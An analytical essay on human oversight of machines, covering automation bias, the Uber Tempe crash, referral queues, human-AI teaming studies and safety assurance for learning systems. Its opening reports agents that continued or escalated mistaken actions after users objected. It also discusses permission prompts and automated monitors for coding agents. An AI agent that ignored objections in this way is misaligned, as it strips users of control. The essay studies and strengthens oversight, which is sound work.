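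Software agents often act too quickly for their users to intervene in time. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies incidents in which agents failed the people they worked for. In 54 of one group of 60 incidents, the user could intervene only late or not at all. In 25 of 42 failed attempts to regain control, the agent continued or escalated its mistaken actions after the user had objected. These are all cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often agents fail this way. They suggest that a stop command should cut off the agent's access to its tools, because a model may receive an objection and carry on.

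### How people miss problems

People get worse at watching for rare events the longer they do it. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, which *Quantitative description of cognitive fatigue in repetitive monotonous tasks* (2026) defines as a probability of critical errors that changes with time on the task. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a related experiment with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software and, under manual approval, asks the user's permission for individual commands. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more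 requests.

Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Unless the command's timing was random, the testers who had already clicked through 50 requests may have been the hastier ones. The testers also had none of their own work at risk, and Anthropic published the result to justify replacing manual approval with an automatic check. Even so, testers missed about five in six dangerous commands early in the session, so fatigue can explain only a small part of the failure. Outside the experiment, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, but most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure is weaker evidence than it looks.

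A person can also stay busy and still lose track of what the machine is doing. Researchers call this a loss of *situation awareness*, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied something close to it in 36 people who did programming tasks with a coding agent. Each participant received correct code, code with a defect that made the checks fail, and code with a silent defect that passed them. The researchers recorded participants' gaze, clicks and heart activity.

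The participants readily identified faulty code when the failure was visible, but they often missed silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others misread evidence of the defect. The study did not test situation awareness directly, but it shows that activity and confidence are poor signs of it. These misses are also consistent with *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026), which found that some professional developers treat test results as guarantees that an agent's code is correct.

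*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

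Experience helped a good deal, but the experts still got more than half of these cases wrong. The AI product was fictional, and hospitals might soon stop using a real one that got 30% of images wrong. It is hard to say which way this affects the result. Doctors might grow suspicious of a product that fails so often. If so, rarer errors would be even harder to catch.

Wrong advice can also leave people worse off than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made a correct decision ten times as likely, which presumably refers to the odds, since a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold. Wrong advice made the professionals significantly less accurate than they were without AI. The paper adds that explanations do not reliably help and can increase trust in a wrong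 answer.

Skill loss takes longer and is harder to test. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in "Ironies of Automation" that automation leaves people to step in when it fails but takes away the routine practice that would prepare them to do so. A proper experiment would test people without the machine before and after months of using it, and compare them with a group that never used it. Dissanayake and colleagues have much weaker evidence, from interviews they held before their experiment. One of the 12 people interviewed reported "getting rusty" at coding because AI now generated all the code, but this is only an impression, and the person may be wrong about the cause. If the same thing happens to pilots, a pilot who rarely identifies vehicles herself will take longer to understand a wrong label, and could miss the ten-second limit even when paying full attention.

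### The Uber crash

The Uber test car that Elish mentions killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system, and one operator sat at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

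| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman; the system classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification alternates between "other" and "vehicle" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round her | Looking down |
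| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and starts a one-second pause, without an alert | Looks up about one second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes over | Starts to steer |

The system never classified the woman as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Whenever its classification of her changed, it discarded its record of her movement and treated her as a new object. It repeatedly failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path.

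Uber had built in the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the pause, the operator was supposed to recognise the danger and take over. Then the system would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision without exceeding its braking limit. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

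Nothing in the car prompted the operator to look up in time. The system did not show her that it was tracking an object whose classification kept changing, and it did not alert her when it predicted the collision. For the last 19 minutes of the trip, the tablet that connected her with the system had shown nothing that needed a response. When the alert came, it left her a fifth of a second to react, too little for even the most attentive driver.

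The operator could have seen the woman without an alert, however. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. But the operator's phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she kept the phone, once for 26.5 seconds. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times.

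The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. It also called her distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", in which people monitor a system less carefully because it seldom fails. She had completed this route 73 times with the system driving, and Uber's cars had travelled it about 50,000 times. Watching a show is a more deliberate lapse than losing concentration, and one crash is not enough to tell how a more conscientious operator would have done. But Uber had reason to expect the problem. In the 11 months up to February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, although it rarely checked the videos from inside its cars. About five months before the crash, it also removed the second operator from each car.

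In *Toward a Physics of Interdependence for Autonomous Human-Machine Systems*, Lawless (2022) considers the crash a failure of teamwork. He argues that the car and its operator formed an "inferior team" because they acted independently. He wants machines to alert their human partners to any change that affects the team, and he expects future machines to detect when a person has become complacent. Uber's car could have warned the operator that it could not settle on a classification, and the camera facing her could have detected that she was looking down.

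This describes the missing communication well, but "independent" seems the wrong word. The car depended on the operator for emergency braking, and she depended on it for nearly everything else, but they didn't exchange the information that dependence required.

The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic brakes, like better teamwork, could have saved the woman. Uber switched them off whenever its driving system was on, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritise between the systems' commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. Even if the driver did nothing, it avoided the collision in 17 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked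 perfectly, so the real brakes might have done worse. Still, automatic brakes are a much better safeguard than a conversation when harm is only a second or two away, because they need no help from the driver.

### When too many decisions arrive

Most referrals, in which a machine passes a decision up to a person, allow more time than the Uber operator had. The person may still respond too late if they are busy with earlier referrals. Suppose the invented delivery firm has grown, and its duty manager receives twelve referrals an hour. Each takes her four minutes on average, so they fill 48 minutes of the hour, or 80% of her time, and leave twelve minutes free.

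The trouble is that referrals don't arrive evenly. Three may come at once, after ten minutes with none, and she cannot save up the idle minutes. The simplest mathematical model of such a queue is called M/M/1. It has one person who takes cases in order of arrival, and both the gaps between cases and the handling times vary at random (in an exponential distribution). If s is the average handling time and u is the share of her time that referrals fill, then:

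average wait = s × u / (1 − u)

For the duty manager this is 4 × 0.8 / 0.2, or 16 minutes. With her own four minutes added, the van gets an answer after 20 minutes on average. The wait rises steeply as her spare time shrinks:

| Referrals per hour | Share of her time | Average wait before she starts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40% | 2.7 minutes |
| 10 | 67% | 8 minutes |
| 12 | 80% | 16 minutes |
| 14 | 93% | 56 minutes |
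| 20 | 133% | No stable average; the queue keeps growing |

She can handle at most 15 referrals an hour, so at 20 an hour the backlog grows by about five every hour. If a hospital needs a decision within 15 minutes, the model predicts that even at 12 referrals an hour, 47% will miss that deadline.

Real waits can be shorter or longer than the model predicts. If every referral took exactly 4 minutes, the average wait would be only 8 minutes. A snowstorm would lengthen the wait by delaying many vans at once and causing a burst of referrals. A designer should therefore test the queue on the firm's worst days as well as its average ones.

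If the duty manager spends three minutes on each referral instead of four, the average wait falls from 16 minutes to 4.5. The easiest way to save that minute is to read less carefully. The firm's statistics would then show quicker answers and no backlog, so nobody would notice the problem until she approved something harmful.

Many companies rely on human reviewers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 AI systems in use, 74% of which depended mainly on people to evaluate their work. It also points out that reviewers' capacity for oversight depends on their workload.

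### Fewer interruptions, better chosen

The formula suggests sending the duty manager fewer referrals, and some evidence indicates that better selection can achieve this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports on two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. Presumably the second was better at identifying its own doubtful cases. If the delivery firm had 30 decisions an hour, the first system would send the duty manager about 11.8 and the second about 8.9. At four minutes each, the average wait would be about 14.5 minutes with the first system and 5.8 with the second.

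However, the remaining referrals may be harder. At the National Academies workshop, Cristina Banks described a call centre that automated its easy calls. The staff became more stressed because they went from one difficult call to the next without a break. If the duty manager received only eight referrals an hour but each took six minutes, she would again be busy 80% of the time. The average wait would be 24 minutes, even though a firm that counted only referrals would think it had reduced the problem.

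Putting urgent cases first helps more reliably. Suppose two of her twelve hourly referrals are urgent and go to the front of the queue, without interrupting the one she is working on. In the same model, the urgent referrals wait 3.7 minutes on average instead of 16, while the others wait about 18.5. This only works if the software can recognise what is urgent, which Uber's system would not have done until the last 1.2 seconds.

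Companies can also ask people to approve a plan instead of individual commands. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users rejected 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of its requests to run a single command. They may often have wanted a different program, so this does not prove they were better at spotting danger. But people have time to think about a plan, because the agent has not started to act on it, and one plan can replace dozens of small requests.

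Anthropic has gone further by giving most routine approvals to an automatic check. The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with the 1,053 testers. Its behavior is hard to predict, as with any learned component, and the evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. People may well take more care when such requests are rare, but the experiment did not test this.

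Alarms raise the same problem of selection. Suppose one in 1,000 of the pilot's labels is dangerously wrong, and an alarm catches 99% of these but also goes off for 2% of the harmless ones. Over 100,000 labels, it would give 99 real warnings and 1,998 false ones. A stricter alarm that caught 90% of the dangerous labels and went off for 0.1% of the harmless ones would give 90 real warnings and about 100 false ones. The stricter alarm would miss nine more dangerous labels, but if the pilot ignored one in ten warnings from the first alarm and none from the second, she would heed about 89 real warnings with the first and 90 with the second.

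Uber's one-second pause was meant to avoid false alarms, but it withheld the warning when the operator most needed it. After the crash, Uber removed the pause and told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased. By then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so it is hard to know whether the same would be true at the 45 mph it had allowed before.

### Helping people pay attention

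An *attention-aware interface* is designed to direct a person's eyes to what matters. *Design Principles for AI-Assisted Attention Aware Systems* (Nicosia and Kristensson, 2021) describes systems that identify possible targets in a scene and make the operator more likely to notice them, for example by changing how strongly they stand out. Possible uses include air traffic control and armoured vehicles. On the pilot's display, the software might brighten a vehicle she has not yet looked at.

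The six design principles come from an analysis of how such a system should function, which is useful to a designer but does not show that operators notice more. The interface could also make automation bias worse. If the software fails to recognise a school bus, it will brighten everything else and draw the pilot's attention away from the bus. A fair trial would therefore have to include targets that the software misses and count how many the operators find with and without the highlighting.

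Another approach is to monitor the person. Gillespie wants his Level 2 software to track the team leader's workload, and in the delivery firm it could start by measuring the length of the queue. After the crash, Uber installed cameras that alert the operator and a supervisor when the operator has looked away from the road for several seconds, and it brought back the second operator. The NTSB concluded cautiously that making these changes "begins to address" the failures of oversight, but nobody had yet compared the new measures with the old arrangement. A camera would very probably have caught an operator who looked at her phone 23 times in three minutes, but it would not catch one who looks at the road while thinking about something else. The participants who confidently missed silent defects were also looking at their screens.

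*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests more direct measurements. A company can check whether people spend less and less time on each review while approving just as much. It can also plant known errors, called canaries, in the agent's output and count how many the reviewer catches. Anthropic's experiment in effect planted one canary per tester and revealed a weakness that the approval rate alone could not have shown. But canaries add to the workload, and an air force would not plant a false target in a real strike. The pilot would have to be tested in a simulator, where she may be more alert than on her fortieth routine mission.

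The same paper recommends training people to expect particular kinds of error and to recognise when their own attention is flagging. This may help, but the Uber crash suggests that training should not be relied on. The company's training lasted at least three weeks and included exercises in which motorised dummies stepped in front of the car. The operator had completed it and received an award for her performance, but she was not watching the road before the crash.

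Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke (2025), in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, discuss designs that slow people down on purpose. For example, the software might withhold its answer until the user has made their own judgement. This should make automation bias less likely, because the person has something to compare the answer with. They rely on argument and earlier studies rather than a new experiment, and they note that people still have to make sense of the machine's answer afterwards. They also accept that high automation may be better when time is short. A radiologist can usually take another minute, but a pilot with ten seconds probably doesn't have time to judge every vehicle twice.

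The critical-loop book has a chapter on human factors methods for defence. Human factors is the study of how people work with equipment, and its usual methods can measure the time and load conditions. A *task analysis* breaks the pilot's job into steps and records what information each step needs and how long it takes. Researchers can then put pilots in a simulator, give them realistic workloads and long quiet periods, and insert wrong labels without warning.

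Such a trial would also provide the evidence that Green wants from government agencies before they rely on human oversight. If 95 out of 100 pilots stopped a wrong strike within ten seconds when fresh, but only 60 did so at the end of a long mission, the air force should plan on 60. It could lengthen the ten seconds, shorten the missions or forbid the software to release a weapon without approval. Requiring approval would remove the deadline, but a tired pilot might still approve the wrong label.

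## Whether the team does better than the person or the machine alone

Adding a human reviewer to a machine does not always reduce errors, because a reviewer who can stop a wrong output can also overrule a correct one. Suppose a machine makes 10,000 decisions and gets 2% of them wrong. The reviewer checks every decision and catches 60% of the errors, but wrongly overrides 1% of the correct outputs.

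| | Machine alone | Machine and reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Machine errors that remain | 200 | 80 |
| Correct outputs that the reviewer spoils | 0 | 98 |
| Total errors | 200 | 178 |
| Error rate | 2% | 1.78% |

She reads 10,000 decisions to remove 22 errors. There are 49 correct outputs for every wrong one, so even if she rarely overrides a correct output, the errors she introduces offset most of the ones she fixes.

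A better machine makes this harder. If e is the machine's error rate, c the share of errors the reviewer catches and f the share of correct outputs she spoils, review reduces errors only when:

c × e > f × (1 − e)

Adding this reviewer reduces errors only if the machine's own error rate is above about 1.6%. If engineers cut that rate to 0.5%, her review would raise the final error rate to about 1.2%.

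Counting errors gives them all equal weight, but errors in a critical decision seldom do equal harm. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a needless override, the same reviewer cuts the total harm by more than half. An air force could therefore reasonably keep a pilot's check that hardly changes label accuracy, provided her corrections mostly stop strikes on the wrong vehicles and her mistakes mostly let a target go.

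### What a team needs in order to win

A team can beat both of its members only if they make different errors and have some way to tell whose answer to take. In the earlier example of the pilot in clear weather and fog, her software was right 90% of the time overall and she was right 85% of the time. Suppose that each label has only two possible values and that her errors are independent of the software's. Over 1,000 labels:

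| | Labels |
|---|---|
| Both are right | 765 |
| Only the software is right | 135 |
| Only the pilot is right | 85 |
| Both are wrong | 15 |

The team would get 985 labels right if it always chose the correct answer when the person and the software disagreed. If it chose at random, it would get 875, which is worse than the software alone. To beat the software, it has to settle more than 135 of the 220 disagreements correctly, or about 61%. The team settles 75% of them correctly if it defers to the software only in clear weather.

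Pairing a person with a machine doesn't help if the same images mislead both, so a less accurate partner that makes mistakes on different images would be more useful.

### The average result

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It includes only experiments that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Many experiments had several conditions or measures, so the analysis covers 370 comparisons.

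They express each result as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A positive value means the team did better.

| Team compared with | Which tasks | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | All | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Better of the two alone | All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Better of the two alone | Decisions | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
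| Better of the two alone | Creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Better of the two alone | Person better than AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Better of the two alone | AI better than person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI usually helped people. If scores follow a bell curve, the average team did better than about 74% of people working alone. But on average, teams did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

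About 85% of the comparisons involved decision tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of options, as the pilot does. Only 34 involved creating something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The average gain in those 34 could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work divides more naturally, because a person can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the machine. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the machine each made the whole decision, and the person then picked the final answer. Only three experiments assigned them separate subtasks in advance, too few to show whether that works better.

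Whether the person or the AI is better alone also matters. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a study that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. If the person's and the AI's errors were independent, and the team always chose the right answer when either had it, the teams could have reached 88% on the hotel reviews and 95% on the birds. The bird team came close to this limit, but the hotel team did worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. This fits the results, but they did not test it.

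Explanations and confidence scores, which designers often add to help people choose, made no significant difference.

The average does not necessarily apply to every team, because results varied between experiments far more than chance would explain. The comparison is also slightly unfair to teams, because it measures each one against whichever member happened to score better in that experiment. The analysis leaves out tasks that neither partner can do alone. Laboratory results may also not carry over to real work. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) mentions a review of 76 studies of people working with autonomous machines, most of them in laboratories.

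Vaccaro and colleagues think the team should be compared with the unaided person where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. If the air force requires a pilot's approval anyway, it should want to know whether the software improves her decisions. But even if it does, that would not show that her approval makes the software safer, which is the usual claim for keeping a human in the loop. The air force would also have to test the software alone to show that.

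### Newer models

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. As of 26 October 2026, their analysis covered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Teams again did better than people alone (g = +0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35, with a 95% interval from −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out eight outlying experiments shrinks the second effect to −0.20.

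Only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone. The other 397 may show that people do better with AI, but they cannot show whether the team does better than the AI alone.

One encouraging result from 2024 does not seem to have held up. In the older studies, when the person was stronger than the AI, teams beat the person alone, and therefore the better of the two, by 0.46. In the new analysis, teams beat unaided people by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when the person was. Perhaps this is because a language model's wrong answer is harder to recognise than a wrong bird label, but the analysis does not test this.

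Two other findings are more hopeful. Teams did better when the person and machine divided the work, even compared with the better of the two alone. Explanations, which made no significant difference in 2024, were associated with larger gains over people alone. Both results are exploratory because Vaccaro and colleagues examined many features without correcting for the number of tests. Experiments that divide the work may also differ from the others in other ways.

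AI agents found the papers, decided which to include and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves. They also had a model from another company audit samples of 30, and its judgments matched 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions to include a paper. The samples were small, and different models may make the same mistakes.

The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed experiments, and because peer review takes time, many of them probably used models well behind the best of late 2026. Stronger models could make the result worse for teams. As the machine's error rate falls, a reviewer has fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs that she could wrongly change, and she will gain little from a better model unless the team also changes how it works.

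### Coactive design

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, offer a method for working out what each side needs from the other once the work is divided. They call interdependence *hard* if one member cannot do the job without the other, and *soft* if help only makes the work quicker or more reliable. A blind person's need for a guide dog on an unfamiliar street is hard, while a colleague's "Watch your step" is soft. In their experience, great teams differ from good ones in how well they handle soft interdependence.

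Their method looks for three properties, each of which should work in both directions:

- *Observability*: each member can see what matters about the other's condition, knowledge and intentions.
- *Predictability*: each acts regularly enough for the other to plan around it.
- *Directability*, which the National Academies' committee wants researchers to study more: each can steer the other by an order, a suggestion or a warning.

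The designer first breaks the job into subtasks and lists the abilities each one requires. For every possible performer, she notes whether it can do the subtask reliably, unreliably, partly or not at all. She then notes whether and how another team member could help. Each kind of help she decides to support creates requirements. If a person is to tell a robot whether it can drive over some rocks, the robot must ask at the right moment, the person must be able to see the rocks, and the answer must change what the robot does.

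Johnson and colleagues' team used the method in 2013 in a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. An operator had to guide a simulated humanoid robot across rough ground, drive a car and connect a hose to a tap, all over a link with a delay of at least half a second. Part of their analysis looked like this:

| Subtask | Robot | Operator | What the team built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepping without falling | Able | Can add little because of the delay | Reliable walking software |
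| Recognising the hose | Unable | Easily able | A virtual hose that the operator drags into place on a 3D model |
| Positioning the hand | Not fully reliable | Not fully reliable | Ways for either to do it, with help from the other |
| Checking the grip | Unable | Able, from the right angle | A view that the operator can turn in any direction |

At first, the engineers tried to automate the grasp by replaying a recorded sequence of movements. This kept failing because the robot could not check its own grip and the operator had no chance to check it. They then let the operator step through the sequence and see each movement before it happened, but any failure still meant starting again. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step. The team ran 50 such sequences in the contest's five hose runs. Half needed no intervention and eight failed, but the team recovered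 from all eight.

Keeping a backup way to control the arm also helped. The operator gave 99% of arm commands by dragging a virtual arm and 1% by moving single joints. Without the single-joint commands, the team would have failed three of the five runs.

The team came first of 26, scoring 52 of a possible 60 points to the runner-up's 39. This is encouraging, but one win doesn't show how much the method contributed compared with the team's walking software or its operators' skill. Johnson and colleagues, who were judging their own approach, accept that a creative designer could have had the same ideas without the method. Still, neither the operator nor the robot could have done the hose task alone, so the contest is an example of the kind of teamwork that the 2024 meta-analysis leaves out.

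The method also identifies faults that a general call for teamwork would not reveal. For instance, the Uber operator lacked observability because the car never showed her that its classification kept changing. But the method does not give operators more time. The contest allowed 30 minutes for each attempt, and the robot's operator often paused it to look around, which a pilot with ten seconds could not do.

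### Lawless's theory of interdependence

Lawless is looking for a general law of teams. He starts from a National Academies claim, quoted in *Autonomous human-machine teams*, that a team's performance "is not decomposable to, or an aggregation of, individual performances". The pilot example supports a modest version of this claim, because with the pilot at 85% and the software at 90%, the team could do worse than the software or be nearly perfect.

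But anyone who also knows how often the team members' errors coincide, and how the members settle disagreements, can calculate the team's result. Lawless goes further, claiming that nobody can separate a working team into its parts to see why it works. This claim seems too strong, because Johnson and colleagues did much of that for the hose task.

In Lawless (2024), in *Bidirectional Human-AI/Machine Collaborative and Autonomous Teams*, the theory takes the form of a trade-off:

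ΔSEP × ΔMEP ≥ C

In physics, entropy is roughly a measure of how far energy has spread out and become unavailable for work. Lawless uses "structural entropy production" (SEP) to mean the energy a team wastes on holding itself together, as when teammates constantly fight or an organisation has more staff than its competitors need for the same work. "Maximum entropy production" (MEP) represents the team's overall performance. Members of a well-fitted team waste little energy on each other and have more left for the task, so SEP should fall when a new member fits.

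This is a sensible description of teams, since a pilot who spends half her time disputing her software's output has less time to watch where she is going.

The formula is harder to accept. Lawless gives no value or unit for C, and the inequality is too strong if taken literally as a product of two quantities. If C were 12 and a team cut its SEP from 4 to 2, its MEP would have to be at least 6 instead of 3. The inequality would also rule out a group of three friends who never quarrel and never do any work. In words, Lawless claims only that a team with little internal waste "has a chance" to be productive, which is weaker than the formula and much more plausible.

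His data are about large organisations and countries. He compared the number of employees at the largest oil producers, and later the size of the largest militaries, and found more redundancy in less free countries. Using UN data on the Middle East and North Africa, he found that countries with better-educated people were freer, more innovative and less corrupt. He has also compared leading economies on measures such as the time it takes to start a business and energy use per person.

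These are indirect signs of efficiency, not measurements of entropy, and none comes from a human-machine team. Countries also differ in many other ways. For example, a state oil company may employ too many people because the government wants to create jobs, regardless of how well its teams fit together. Lawless also likens interdependence to quantum entanglement, because in both cases the state of one part depends on the other. That is an analogy, and his 2022 paper describes the whole project as "physics-in-progress".

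Lawless treats redundancy as waste, but safety-critical work often keeps a spare person or part in case the first one fails. By his measure, Uber made its test team leaner when it removed the second operator from each car. To be useful, the theory would have to distinguish idle staff from backups, perhaps by measuring how teams perform when one member fails. Researchers could test the idea of fit on real teams by swapping one piece of software for another and recording the team's results and how long people spend resolving disagreements.

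### Challenge between opposed views

Lawless counts quarrels as waste, but he wants teams to argue when the right course is uncertain. He thinks debate works best between opposed viewpoints. He objects to seeking consensus because it lets a minority block a decision, a view he bases partly on a case study of radioactive waste clean-up. He prefers majority rule, under which people can disagree strongly and still reach a decision. A court works similarly, with rules that limit the argument and a point at which it ends.

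Majority rule cannot settle a disagreement between one pilot and one machine, so the leader has to decide. This reduces Lawless's proposal to letting each side object. He wants the machine to flag problems with the team's decisions and to protect people from a member who has become dangerous. One of his examples is the Germanwings co-pilot who killed everyone aboard an airliner in 2015. An objection would not have stopped him, so this case supports an automatic takeover more than a debate.

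His case for challenge fits a mistaken drone strike better. *Risk Determination versus Risk Perception* (2022) examines a strike in Afghanistan whose risk the Department of Defense misjudged after a rushed assessment. It might well have helped to have someone argue that the target may be innocent, with enough time and authority to be heard. But a single failure cannot show how often a challenge would prevent such mistakes or how often it would stop a justified strike. People in a hurry may also dismiss the challenger.

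The earlier example of a machine that makes 200 errors in 10,000 decisions shows what a challenger would have to achieve. If this separate system objects to 70% of the errors and 5% of the correct outputs, the team leader has 630 objections to consider instead of 10,000 decisions. If she settles nine in ten of them correctly, she removes 126 errors and adds 49, which leaves 123 errors, compared with 178 when the reviewer read everything.

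This works only if the challenger detects things that the machine misses. A copy of the same software, trained on the same images, would repeat most of its errors. A system that uses radar, or an analyst who knows which vehicles usually park on that road, would be a better challenger. The leader also has to study each objection properly. If she settled only three in four objections correctly, the team would make about 218 errors, more than the machine alone.

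## How safety is shown before and during operation

The number of errors a team makes depends on figures such as the share of wrong labels that the pilot catches. Someone has to establish these figures before the team goes into service, and they may change afterwards. Aviation engineers have a well-tested method for showing that ordinary software is safe, but it works poorly for software that has learned its behaviour and barely covers the human team member.

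### Why ordinary certification struggles

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires developers to show that a program meets its requirements and does nothing else. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) outlines the usual method, in which testers write tests for each requirement and then look for parts of the program that never ran during the tests. An unused part may mean that a requirement is missing or the program contains a function nobody asked for.

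This check does not work for a neural network. Almost any image runs through nearly all of the network's code, so a single test can use every part without showing how the network will handle the next image. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) points out that no one can trace a network's individual numbers back to requirements either. According to DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* programme page, existing standards mainly suit systems with a human in the loop, and current methods assume that a system stops learning once it enters service.

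The four difficulties that *Putting AI in the Critical Loop* took from a Pentagon working group also apply to systems other than neural networks. One is the number of possible states. If a label could depend on 40 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it is foggy or whether the vehicle is moving, there are about 1.1 trillion combinations. A simulator that ran 1,000 cases a second would need about 35 years to try them all.

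The environment is unpredictable partly because the team changes it. If the software marks a vehicle, the pilot may turn towards it, and the camera then records a different stretch of road. Engineers cannot test this by replaying an old flight, because the recording stays the same whatever the software does.

A system can behave in ways its designers didn't expect even when every part passes its own tests. Suppose the software reports low confidence in fog, as it should, and the display hides low-confidence labels to avoid clutter. In fog, the screen would then be empty, and the pilot might think the road is clear.

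Communication between person and machine is hard to test because people do not always respond the same way. A pilot who misses a warning in the simulator will probably watch for it next time, so repeating the test can give a different result.

### What a clean record proves

Engineers cannot test everything, so they test a sample. If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. So after n trials without a failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

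Three thousand trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 0.1%, which would still allow up to 100 failures in 100,000 labels. A single failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

Commercial aviation is far stricter. Its threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure is one in a billion flight hours, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021). To show that by testing alone, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure, which would take a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying nonstop about 340 years.

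Tests of AI in real aircraft are nowhere near such numbers. Between December 2022 and September 2023, a US programme tested AI on the X-62A, a modified F-16, in 21 flights, according to DefenseScoop (2024). The flights included dogfights against a human pilot. Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI, but Edwards Air Force Base reports that they never had to during the dogfights. Even 21 flawless flights would be compatible with a failure rate of about 13% per flight.

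The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. Thousands of images from one flight along one road are closer to one trial than to thousands. If a fifth of the 3,000 clean trials took place in fog, the limit on the failure rate in fog is 3/600, or 0.5%. The number of people tested also matters, because if ten pilots flew all the trials without failing, up to about a quarter of all pilots might still be unable to do the job.

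When the supplier installs a new version of the software, the count of trials strictly speaking returns to zero, because the earlier trials tested a different program. The count also restarts if new training changes how pilots respond to warnings. Many changes will be too small to matter, and repeating the trials each time would be wasteful. But if the trials are not repeated, the claim of safety depends on a separate argument that the old evidence still applies.

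### The assurance case

An *assurance case* sets such arguments out where others can examine them. It is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Take the pilot who has ten seconds to stop her software from releasing a weapon. The air force might claim that, on desert roads in clear daylight, at most 1 in 1,000 releases hits the wrong vehicle. A short case for this could have three parts:

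| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The software picks the wrong vehicle at most 2% of the time | Tests on images of such roads | The supplier has since updated the software |
| The pilot stops at least 95% of wrong releases | Simulator missions with planted errors | The missions were short, or the pilots expected errors |
| The software works only in these conditions | Tests of a weather check that disables it | The check does not recognise dust |

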